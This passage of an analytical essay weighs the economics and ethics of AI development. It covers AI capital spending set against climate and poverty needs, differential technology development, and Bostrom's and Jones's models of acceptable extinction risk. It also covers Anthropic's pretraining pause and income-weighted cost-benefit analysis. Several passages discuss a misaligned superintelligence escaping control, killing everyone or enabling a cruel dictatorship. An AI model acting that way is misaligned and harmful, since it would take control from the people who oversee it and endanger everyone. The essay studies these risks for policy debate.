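| Purpose | Billion dollars a year |
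|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five companies, 2026 | up to 828 |
| Cutting emissions: average need, 2025–30 | 7,800 |
| Cutting emissions: actual investment, 2024 | 1,907 |
| Adaptation in developing countries: need by 2035 | 305 |
| Cash transfers to nearly end extreme poverty | 304 |

If the companies spent all $828 billion on cutting emissions, they would close only about 14 percent of the gap between needed and actual investment, so the AI boom is not the main reason climate investment falls short. But the same sum would pay for both the adaptation and the cash transfers, with more than $200 billion left over. The opportunity cost looks much worse when compared with the needs of the poorest people than with those of the energy system.

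The usual reply is that this money would never have gone to the poor. Investors give it to Amazon expecting a return, and if Amazon built fewer data centres, it would probably build something else profitable or return cash to shareholders. Climate finance follows the same pattern. Abraham and colleagues found that about 90 percent of private climate money since 2019 has stayed in the country it came from. The least developed countries received $36 billion in 2024, less than 2 percent of climate finance from all sources.

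This is very probably right as a prediction, but it concerns the baseline. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use, whether or not anyone would choose it. A man who spends his savings on a yacht doesn't show that he spent them well by saying he would otherwise have bought a racehorse. Which measure matters depends on who is deciding. An official who can only approve or refuse a data centre should use the baseline, because refusing it would send no money to Malawi. Shareholders, or a parliament that can tax the companies, could redirect the money, so they should consider the best use they could make of it.

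The reply is also weaker for clean energy in rich countries, where investors can earn a good return. Private investors supplied 62 percent of the world's climate finance in 2023 and 2024. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses. That would hurt solar and wind power especially, because almost all their costs come upfront. A $100 million solar farm financed over 25 years costs $7.1 million a year at 5 percent interest and $8.6 million at 7 percent, which is 21 percent more. A gas-fired station would be less affected, since much of its cost is fuel. AI companies may not have raised interest rates by anywhere near two percentage points, but even a small rise would make some clean projects unprofitable.

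### Energy, talent and political attention

Competition is more direct for resources whose supply cannot grow quickly. A data centre that takes a grid connection may keep a wind farm or an electric steelworks waiting for one. Big technology companies accounted for 43 percent of the contracts to buy clean power in 2024, and those contracts help developers finance new plants. But if planning rules and grid connections limit how many plants developers can build, some of the electricity these companies buy would otherwise have replaced coal.

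Talented people are also scarce, since training an engineer takes years. Someone who designs AI chips could probably have worked on power electronics or batteries, but AI companies can pay far more than most employers in those fields. Other fields lose less when a person's skills don't transfer. For example, an expert in training language models might be only an average plant breeder.

Political attention is the hardest to measure. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that governments have pledged over 70 percent less public money this year to help developing countries deal with climate change. Total foreign aid fell by 23 percent in 2025, the steepest annual fall on record. Donovan suspects that hope for superintelligence makes such cuts easier, because there seems less reason to spend money on our problems now if a machine will soon solve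 them. Some officials may well think this way, but Donovan doesn't show that such thinking caused any particular cut. Abraham and colleagues attribute the pressure on climate funding to tight budgets, competing demands and higher interest rates.

### Building first and repairing later

Eric Schmidt's argument for committing fully to data centres is the best-known case for accepting environmental harm now in the hope that AI will repair it. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* dates his remarks to 1 October 2024, at an energy summit held by a think tank he funds. Schmidt expected AI's demand for power to exceed any savings from better batteries and power lines. ITPro's *'We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway'* quotes him more fully, saying that the world would miss its climate goals because "we're not organized to do it" and that he would "rather bet on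 AI solving the problem than constraining it".

He has good evidence that the world will miss its goals. Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026) reports that governments' current pledges would cut emissions by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2035, or 9 percent if countries carried out every pledge in full. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60 percent. But further emissions would still do harm even if the world missed its goals.

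For the bet to pay off, three things have to be true:

1. The AI arrives in time.
2. It can repair the damage, which includes getting people to pay for the repair and permit it.
3. The damage is reversible.

If each of the three conditions has an independent 60 percent chance of holding, all three hold about 22 percent of the time. Waiting for the AI would then break even on average only if it could undo nearly five times the damage people did while waiting.

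That is less demanding than it sounds if we count only the damage data centres cause. ITPro cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that they will emit 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon through 2030, about three times as much as they would without generative AI. Those emissions would warm the planet by roughly 0.001°C. Five times 2.5 billion tonnes is less than four months of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and AI might plausibly save that much by making power grids and factories more efficient. However, Elsayed-Ali (2025) points out that Google's and Microsoft's own emissions had risen by 48 and 29 percent respectively, even though both companies advertise AI as a way to cut emissions.

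The bet becomes much worse if governments use it as a reason to delay cutting all other emissions. Each year of delay adds about 43 billion tonnes, and the AI would have to be able to remove around 200 billion tonnes to make up for it.

Some losses, such as heatwave deaths, melted ice sheets and most extinctions, would remain even if the AI could remove all that carbon dioxide. Cutting research could also make the repair harder. Donovan argues that a superintelligence would still need observations of the world, and he lists climate monitoring among the things societies may have dismantled by the time superintelligence fails to appear. If an ocean buoy is missing, nobody can later recover the temperatures it would have recorded.

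*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* considers the defence that the bet's benefit to future generations might outweigh any present harm. The chapter replies that the size of the benefit is irrelevant without good reason to expect it. That goes too far, because even a small chance of a very large benefit is worth something. Recent progress has also made the chapter's doubts about timing less convincing. But its complaint that enthusiasts leave out the details applies to Schmidt, who did not explain how the repair would work.

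### What can wait for a superintelligence

Leaving work to a future AI is sometimes sensible. If AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than chemists can, a chemist who screens molecules by hand today makes a difference only until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this example to show that people can leave some problems to an "aligned" superintelligence, one that does what its makers intend. But they reject the view that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. They say many people who expect superintelligence think a misaligned one would permanently take power from humanity, while an aligned one would solve everything else.

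They answer that some problems arrive too early for superintelligence to help. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country before anyone has a superintelligence that could prevent it, and the superintelligence would then belong to that group. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it is good enough to help people sort true claims from false.

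In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes before the problem does. The rules governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not speed this up much if people still have to agree to the terms. Elected leaders also serve for several years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives may have won their elections long before.

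The United States and China could agree now, while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning everything can expect a fifth of the gains on average. It would do much better to accept a guaranteed fifth, which could make all its people rich, than to run an 80 percent risk of getting nothing. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very hard, though they hope AI could help.

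By the same reasoning, only some work on poverty and climate change can wait for future AI. A government might reasonably leave part of the search for better battery materials until then, but it cannot put off feeding this year's hungry children or collecting tissue from a dying species. Abandoning battery research completely would still be reckless, because the government can only guess when the AI will arrive.

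### Speeding up protection first

Governments can try to change the order in which technologies arrive, as well as choosing whether to build or wait. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early version in ancient China, where followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of how to defend cities, hoping to make wars of conquest impractical.

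Suppose a technology that lets amateurs make a deadly virus will arrive in 2030, and a system for detecting and stopping new outbreaks will arrive in 2034. If the chance of an attack is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one attack in the four unprotected years is about 19 percent. Bringing the defence forward by two years and delaying the dangerous technology by one would leave one unprotected year, with a 5 percent chance of an attack. People would end up with the same two technologies but face much less risk in between.

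The protective technology can also be a substitute for the harmful one. The working paper *Differential technology development* uses low-emission energy as its model, because governments favoured it over fossil fuels instead of trying to make every power station harmless. In a later version of the paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that governments could apply the principle through research funding and regulation, and they consider AI and synthetic biology especially promising areas for it.

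Benefits and dangers are harder to separate in general-purpose AI than in power stations. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. A model can't design vaccines without information about what makes a virus dangerous. A better training method may improve all these abilities at once. Some protection also has to come after the danger, because researchers can't fully test methods for controlling a very capable AI until they have one.

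MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI "is not a single technology" and that people can still influence which systems and products come first. They suggest investing early in forecasting tools, systems that check claims and arguments, and advisers for governments. Collecting good data in these areas could make such tools available sooner, even if they run on general models. Companies could also let hospitals and software engineers use a new model before releasing it to everyone else.

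These measures could give defenders a useful head start, but they restrict who uses a general model and for what, without removing its dangerous abilities. Unlike a tool that can only forecast the monsoon, a general model that forecasts it might also help someone design a virus, so its maker would have to block such requests reliably and keep thieves from copying the model.

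## Weighing large benefits against a chance of catastrophe

Restricting who can use a model would not remove the danger that a superintelligence escapes control and kills everyone, so anyone who wants its benefits has to decide how much risk to accept. People usually do this by comparing the expected value of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 90 percent chance of saving 10 million lives and a 10 percent chance of killing 20 million people would save a net 7 million lives on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20).

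Comparing expected deaths treats some very different dangers alike. A technology that kills 4 million people on average might be certain to kill about 4 million, or it might have a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover. An expected-value calculation reflects that view only if it counts extinction as a greater loss than the deaths it involves. Most models of superintelligence by economists and philosophers don't do this.

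### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. If nobody builds it, he argues, everyone will still die of age and disease, as about 170,000 people do every day. He therefore rejects the comparison several writers have made to Russian roulette, since someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. He is partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

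The comparison suits an individual better than it suits humanity. A patient who dies in surgery leaves other people behind, but if superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no later generations. Bostrom sets that loss aside by taking a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He then compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one:

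1. Without it, people alive today will live another 40 years on average. Life expectancy at birth is about 73, and half of the world's people are younger than about 30.
2. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.
3. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
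4. That is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97 percent.

The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If the annual risk of death is a constant m, life expectancy is 1/m years, so a large fall in m allows a very high limit on the acceptable chance of catastrophe. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would be two thirds.

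### How long to wait

Developers can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, and people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. The delay that gives people the longest lives on average is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. A 10 percent cut each year corresponds to an r of 0.105. If the formula gives zero or less, the developers should launch at once.

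| Risk removed each year | Best delay if the risk today is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The delay is longest at moderate rates of progress, because very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. In the case with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, the developers launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year's work would cut the risk by nearly 2 percentage points. But in the model 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, each of whom would have had an 81 percent chance of surviving the launch, so these deaths would cancel out the benefit of the lower risk.

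That 2.5 percent is too high. Bostrom gets it from the life expectancy of 40 years by assuming that people's risk of death never changes, so 1 in 40 die each year. The actual rate is about 0.8 percent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still far from old age. It will rise as today's population ages, but it will take decades to reach 2.5 percent. The model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay about threefold, and developers who used the real death rate would wait until the risk fell well below 19 percent.

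Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount it by 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now. In the same case, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. Discounting has a much bigger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good, the highest acceptable risk rises to 72 percent and the best delay falls to 6.7 years.

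People may also value each extra year less the longer they already expect to live. Few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom allows for this by raising the number of life-years to the power of 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. This makes the best delays longer. But under this formula, people with 40 years left would still accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 103 years, which most people would probably refuse too. The figure comes from research on ordinary lifespans, so it may be a poor guide to how people would value centuries of life.

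### A pause after the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system that could become a superintelligence and before they release it widely. Researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work, rather than study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

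Suppose the finished system has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and four months of tests and repairs would cut that to 14 percent. About 20 million people would die of ordinary causes during the wait, but the lower risk would save 480 million lives on average. A few years later, another four months might only cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.9. That would save 8 million lives on average, fewer than the 20 million lost during the wait. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before using it fully. In some of his scenarios, it also helps to speed up the early research, because people then reach the most productive stage of safety work sooner.

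Safety tests can help developers decide when to end the pause. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 80 percent or 5 percent. If it passes three tests in a row, the chance that it is the more dangerous kind falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent. But if the two possible risks are 20 and 10 percent, three passes lower that chance only to about 41 percent. Such tests are therefore much better at catching very dangerous systems than at distinguishing a fairly dangerous system from one half as dangerous.

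Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early to be useful, move the work to less careful developers or the military, or become a permanent ban. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that these leads last a few months, which may be shorter than the pause he recommends. Hurrying towards a dangerous system makes sense only if people can stop once they have it, and a pause of more than a few months would probably require an agreement between rivals.

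### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

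The delay will probably have much less effect on the date of superintelligence. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run while its other research continues.

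By Bostrom's standard, such a short postponement is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly. About 510,000 people die in three days. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them, lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points would more than make up for the delay. The forecast measures only how much later the capabilities arrive. Anthropic's safety researchers get the full six weeks to work on the next model before its training begins, and whether they use that time well matters more than the two or three days.

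Anthropic will also try a waiting period that is closer to the pause Bostrom has in mind. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During the wait, researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay superintelligence by that much.

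Other critics want far more. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver should stop instead of slowing down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the new offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, a pause of the length Bostrom recommends would still leave a considerable risk.

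Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the danger as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully people build and govern AI. Bostrom's timing models partly account for this, since safety work lowers the risk in them. But Bostrom takes the rate of safety progress as given, and companies and governments can raise that rate by assigning more researchers to safety.

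### How much risk faster growth is worth

Bostrom's high limits come mainly from longer lives. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk people should take for faster economic growth. He supposed that advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and that each year of using it has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. He called these risk figures "completely made up", and chose them to show how the trade-off works. The best number of years, T, is the one that maximises

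e^(−δT) × u(c)

The first part is the chance of surviving T years at a yearly risk δ. The second is the well-being u that people get from the consumption c they have reached by then. Everyone who survives keeps that level of consumption forever.

Jones shows that people should stop running the AI when a year of life becomes worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual existential risk. Here g/δ is 10. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra purchase matters less, so the AI should run until the ratio reaches 10.

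How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. In Jones's model it equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much consumption grows.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
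|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

A reasonable person could therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or hardly any, depending on the curvature, which economists dispute. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should not use the AI at all under any of the three curvatures.

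In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent to raise growth to 10 percent. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the highest acceptable risk for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent.

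Lower mortality has this effect because it gives people more life, which is also what a catastrophe would take from them. Extra consumption matters less and less to someone who already has plenty, but in Jones's model a second century of life counts almost as much as the first. By his formula, halving the death rate would justify a risk of nearly 26 percent even if growth did not speed up. In both Jones's results and Bostrom's, large risks look acceptable mostly when people expect AI to make them live much longer.

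### Testing the 1,400 years

People would live an average of 1,400 more years only if treatments stopped ageing and reached almost everyone. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other causes of death. But nobody has yet extended human life by stopping ageing, and Amodei guessed that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

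Lower confidence in the treatments makes surprisingly little difference at first. Suppose a successful superintelligence has only a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 more years and otherwise gives them 45. They can still expect about 180 more years on average, and the limit is 78 percent. If the chance of success is 1 percent, the limit is 32 percent. A small chance of a very long life can thus dominate the calculation without making it wrong. But the answer then depends heavily on a probability nobody can estimate well, and on whether people value 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40.

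Bostrom recognises that superintelligence may arrive through many small steps instead of a single launch, and thinks the same trade-offs would apply. But gradual progress would give people more chances to stop and might bring some of the benefits early. Narrower tools could also lengthen lives, and Bostrom accepts that this would change his answer. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years before launching. Most people would live to see the launch, and about as many would die during the wait as now die in less than ten years.

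The models also leave out fates worse than death. Bostrom argues that the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97 percent, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. But survivors could spend their long lives under a cruel dictator. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years that are as bad as the years after a success would be good. That cancels out a 20 percent chance of success, so the acceptable risk of extinction drops from 97 to 57 percent.

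Adding up life-years can also favor a technology that is certain to kill most people. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. Suppose a superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, so by the model's standard the world should go ahead, but almost nobody would agree. Jones admits that his model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of people, and that many people would want to be more cautious about extinction.

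### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom replaces what people want with an estimate of what would make their lives longest and best. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and people often know little about their own preferences in unfamiliar situations. Even so, most people have aims that life-years don't capture. Parents want their children to grow up, and a scientist may hope others will continue her work after she dies.

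Bostrom thinks people's concern for each other roughly balances out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have more time to wait, but young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. This answers part of the objection, but it covers only concern for people alive now. People alive now may also want humanity to continue, so even an evaluation that counts only existing people should give that wish some weight.

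People also may not want so many years. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If so, superintelligence has less to offer, and it makes sense to wait much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence that they would value living past 800.

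### Counting people who do not exist yet

An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, depending on what we choose. This view can reverse Bostrom's advice, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction. If humanity could otherwise last another million years, waiting a century gives up one ten-thousandth of that time. The wait is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. On the person-affecting view, the same wait would be a disaster, because nearly everyone alive today would die before the launch.

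The two views differ on the main harm of delaying superintelligence. On the person-affecting view, it is the deaths that occur each year. On the impersonal view, new people replace those who die, so the main harm is the chance that a nuclear war or an engineered virus ends humanity first. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 percent, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. On the impersonal view, the best wait is then about 38 years, by which time the risk is below 1 percent. In Bostrom's model, the best wait is 9.4 years, which leaves a risk of 19 percent.

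Jones found that concern for the future does not always favour caution. In his model, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation lives longer too. In his simplest illustration, the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, so someone who adds up everyone's well-being should accept any risk below 50 percent.

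But that result assumes that the only choice is between adopting the AI now and never adopting it. If people could wait 38 years and then adopt it at a 1 percent risk, almost all future generations would still get the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety research, and says it may be best to delay until the risk cannot be reduced further. His argument for accepting large risks for the sake of future people therefore applies only after safety research has stopped lowering the risk.

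Bostrom chose the person-affecting view for this paper without saying that it is the right one, and he draws no policy conclusions directly from the models. The view is defensible, since many philosophers doubt that anybody benefits from being created, and governments spend far more on living citizens than on people who may exist in a thousand years. But governments also pay to store nuclear waste safely for people not yet born, and most people would think it wrong for one generation to enjoy itself in a way that made it the last. If everyone alive agreed to do so, there would be no grounds for calling it wrong under a view that gives no weight to later generations.

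### What it is worth to lower the risk

People who disagree about launching may still agree that the risk should be smaller. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, used the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity.

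How much they should spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years. Research could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Even so, it would be best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year. He then tried ten million combinations of assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the combinations, where the risk was very small or research did little to reduce it, the best level was zero.

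These results give no weight to future generations, so one can favour far more safety research without taking an impersonal view. The exact percentages are less reliable, because agencies developed the $10 million figure for small risks, such as those from pollution and road accidents, and nobody knows how much of the risk from AI can be removed by spending money. The model also compares safety research only with ordinary consumption. One percent of American GDP is nearly $290 billion a year, almost the cost of the cash transfers that could nearly end extreme poverty, and a government that could raise that much would have to choose between the research and the transfers.

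### If the benefits are only partial

A superintelligence might help with some of the world's major problems without bringing very long lives or explosive growth. Suppose it ended extreme poverty, and the 811 million people who now live in it each gained ten years of life. Averaged over everyone alive, that is one more year. By Bostrom's rule, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 to 41 years would justify up to a 2.4 percent risk of killing everyone. If the quality of life of the people lifted out of poverty also doubled, the limit would be about 13 percent.

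That limit is high for solving a single problem because ending poverty would do so much good. But it assumes that poverty would otherwise last forever, and cash transfers could nearly end it for 0.28 percent of world GDP without risking anyone's life. If transfers and narrower tools could provide nine tenths of the benefit, superintelligence would add only the last tenth, and the acceptable risk would be about 1.3 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Taking risks of that size could be justified only if superintelligence made lives much longer, or if there were good reason to think that people will not use the safer remedies.

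Partial progress on climate change would justify even less risk on this method. Suppose a superintelligence prevented 100 million early deaths from heat, floods and failed harvests over the coming century, and each person saved gained 30 years. If all of them were alive today, the average gain across the world's population would be about four and a half months, and the highest acceptable risk would be 0.9 percent. But many of them have not been born yet, so they would not count on the person-affecting view. Someone who counts them as a reason to build superintelligence also has to count the unborn among the losses if it kills everyone, which makes the acceptable risk far lower than 0.9 percent.

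## Who gains, who loses, and how much that should count

Averaging a benefit over everyone alive hides who receives it. Ten more years of life for the 811 million richest people would raise the world average by as much as ten more years for the 811 million poorest, but most people would think the second outcome is better. Economists and philosophers have devised several tests for judging changes that help some people and hurt others, and they can give different results for the same technology.

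### One machine, four tests

Imagine a country where the median income is $40,000 a year. Some people are rich and make $80,000, an equal number are poor and make $20,000, and everyone else is close to the median. A company then invents a machine that cleans buildings and packs goods. Prices fall and profits rise, which leaves each rich person $3,000 a year better off. The people who used to do this work have to take worse jobs, and each poor person ends up $1,000 a year worse off. Gains and losses cancel out for everyone in the middle.

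A change is a Pareto improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. The machine fails this test because the poor lose. It is hard to object to a change that passes, but almost no important invention would pass. Electric light, for example, put candle makers out of work.

The Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, is much easier to pass. The winners only have to gain enough that they could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Each rich person could pay a poor person $1,000 and still be $2,000 better off, so the machine passes. Amartya Sen thought the test was unnecessary if the winners do pay, because the change is then a Pareto improvement, and unconvincing if they don't, because the poor are still $1,000 worse off.

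Cost-benefit analysis usually adds up gains and losses in dollars, so it also approves the machine. But a dollar matters more to someone who has few of them. Analysts can allow for this with distributional weights:

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^ε

The exponent ε measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, as the curvature γ does in Jones's model of AI risk. If the reference income is the median and ε is 1.4, each dollar counts as 2^1.4 ≈ $2.64 for the poor person and 0.5^1.4 ≈ $0.38 for the rich one. The rich person's gain of $3,000 then counts as $1,137 and the poor person's loss of $1,000 counts as $2,639. The machine fails because the weighted loss is larger than the weighted gain.

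Under John Rawls's difference principle, economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. The machine fails this test too, no matter how much the rich gain.

| | Each rich person | Each poor person | Pareto | Kaldor-Hicks | Weighted total | Difference principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | +$3,000 | −$1,000 | Fails | Passes | −$1,502 | Fails |
| No compensation, larger gain | +$7,500 | −$1,000 | Fails | Passes | +$203 | Fails |
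| Each rich person pays a poor person $1,200 | +$1,800 | +$200 | Passes | Passes | +$1,210 | Passes |

In the second row, the poor still lose, but the rich gain so much that the weighted total is positive. A small change in the exponent would reverse that result. At an exponent of 1.4, the rich have to gain about 7 times what the poor lose for the machine to pass, but at 1.5 they have to gain 8 times what the poor lose, and the machine would fail.

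The payment in the third row creates no wealth, so it doesn't change the total in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. With weights, it improves the total by $2,712, because the money is worth about seven times as much to the person who receives it as to the person who pays.

Weighting people's gains and applying the difference principle can lead to different choices even when everyone gains. Suppose a heavier tax would discourage the company from installing some of its machines, so that each rich person gained only $400 and each poor person gained $300. The heavier tax is better under the difference principle, because the poor get $300 instead of $200. But the weighted total is $1,210 with the lighter tax and $943 with the heavier one. Rawls meant his principle for a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and property law, so it fits a choice between two tax systems better than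 a decision about a single machine.

### Weights in government guidance

American agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations under guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Circular A-4* (2023) let them weight the results by income, using the formula above with an exponent of 1.4. OMB pointed out that simply adding up dollars is also a way of weighting, because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. The income weights were optional. An agency that used them still had to show the traditional total, and could not make the weighted figure its main estimate if that figure was less informative.

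OMB noted that agencies had long, in effect, weighted the value of reducing the risk of death by income. Richer people will pay more to avoid a small risk of death, but agencies put the same value on everyone's life. If someone with half the median income would pay only 1/2.64 as much as the average person to avoid a risk, multiplying that amount by a weight of 2.64 gives the average person's figure. OMB therefore told agencies not to apply income weights to this value again.

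The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends the weights because they make a dollar of impact represent the same well-being for rich and poor people. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* objects that they considerably penalize people with higher incomes and that applying them to property losses could be very inefficient.

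Flood barriers illustrate the second point. Suppose a barrier costs taxpayers $50 million. In a town where people have half the median income, it would prevent $20 million of damage, which counts as $53 million after weighting, so the barrier passes, even though the residents would be much better off with the $50 million in cash. In a town with twice the median income, a barrier that prevented $100 million of damage would count for only $38 million and fail, though the residents would gladly pay for it themselves. These cases are a good reason to prefer cash to wasteful projects when both are available. But an agency that regulates buildings or pollution usually can't hand out cash, and without weights it would treat a dollar taken from a cleaner the same as one taken from a banker.

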